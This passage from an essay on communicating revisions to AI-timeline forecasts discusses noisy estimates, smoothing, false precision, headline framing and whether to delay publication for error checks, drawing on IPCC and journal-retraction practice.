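Mowshowitz warns that observations of AI progress are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can change a predicted date dramatically. In the coding-uplift formula with Kokotajlo's August inputs, a 20% error in the doubling time moves the predicted AC date by about four months in either direction. The half-year shift that Kokotajlo and Lifland reported in August was only slightly larger.

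This is a good reason not to announce every small change as news, but a weaker reason to update less often. A forecaster who publishes only after something dramatic will give readers a distorted picture, because quiet months that slightly favour later dates will go unreported. With a fixed schedule, the forecaster has to report those months too. The team could publish every quarter and describe any shift of less than four months as "no clear change".

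A forecaster might instead smooth out the noise by announcing only part of each change. Suppose a forecaster's probability of a SAR in 2027 rises from 20% to 60%, but they publish 40% to avoid looking erratic. The published figure is 20 points below what the forecaster believes, and they already expect the next one to be higher, which breaks the no-drift rule. Any smoothing should happen while the forecaster is deciding how much to trust the new evidence, before settling on 60%.

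### Do exact dates suggest false precision?

A public revision can give a date more precisely than the forecaster knows it. The AI Futures Project recorded Kokotajlo's January 2026 median as "2030.95", which is convenient for drawing a graph, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive that exactly. In August his 80% range for the Automated Coder (AC) was more than three years wide, so readers would have learned almost as much from "late 2027" as from "November 2027".

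Vague language can also do harm. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that expert knowledge can do harm when it makes people too confident, but also when experts are so hesitant that overstated claims displace it. "Likely" in the November summary could mean 55% or 80%, and that difference might change someone's decision about whether to leave university. A reader of the January clarification suggested that the team use a standard set of words for probabilities. A median rounded to the nearest half-year, with an 80% range, would be better still.

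The sea-level example shows that a range can also mislead if it leaves out what is hardest to estimate. In August, Lifland moved his AC forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and told readers so. When forecasters can't put a number on something important, they should name it next to the range.

### Can forecasters control the headlines?

Forecasters can't choose what newspapers print, but they can make the correct comparison easier to copy. In January 2026, journalists had to assemble Kokotajlo's old and new figures themselves, just as reporters had to look up the IPCC's 2035 date. Several of the journalists combined numbers that didn't belong together. A reporter in a hurry could copy the first sentence of the sample notice and get the change right.

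Forecasters also write their own headlines. A subtitle such as "We now think automated AI research is more likely than not in 2027" would have matched the November forecast better than the one the team chose, though it might have drawn fewer clicks.

Before announcing a revision, the team could apply the IPCC's rule about checking summaries by looking for outdated numbers on the scenario's front page, on the model's opening screen and in its most widely shared graphs. All three have confused readers.

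### Should the authors have waited in November?

Lifland and colleagues prioritized speed in November, but they warned readers about possible errors, which was much better than publishing the same analysis without a warning.

When they published, 416 days remained until the end of 2027, so they still had time for some checking. A three-week review would have taken 5% of that time, whereas the IPCC's eight-month procedure for disputed errors would have taken more than half. A few weeks' delay matters little to someone choosing a career, but it could matter to officials considering a pause.

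An expression of concern would have let the authors warn people and check their work. As soon as they had read METR's report, they could have announced in a few sentences that it contradicted their August model, that they expected to move their dates substantially earlier, and that they would publish new figures within three weeks. Meanwhile, one or two outsiders could have looked for mistakes in the calculations, as titotal did with the first model after its release.

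If the authors thought even three weeks was too long to withhold the numbers, they could have published them as provisional and set a date for reporting the results of the checks. They invited corrections but didn't set such a date in their opening note. Andrew Grey, who investigates unreliable medical papers, similarly criticised COPE for saying that retraction notices should appear "as soon as possible". He thinks that deadline is too vague, and that journals should publish the notices within a few weeks of deciding to retract.
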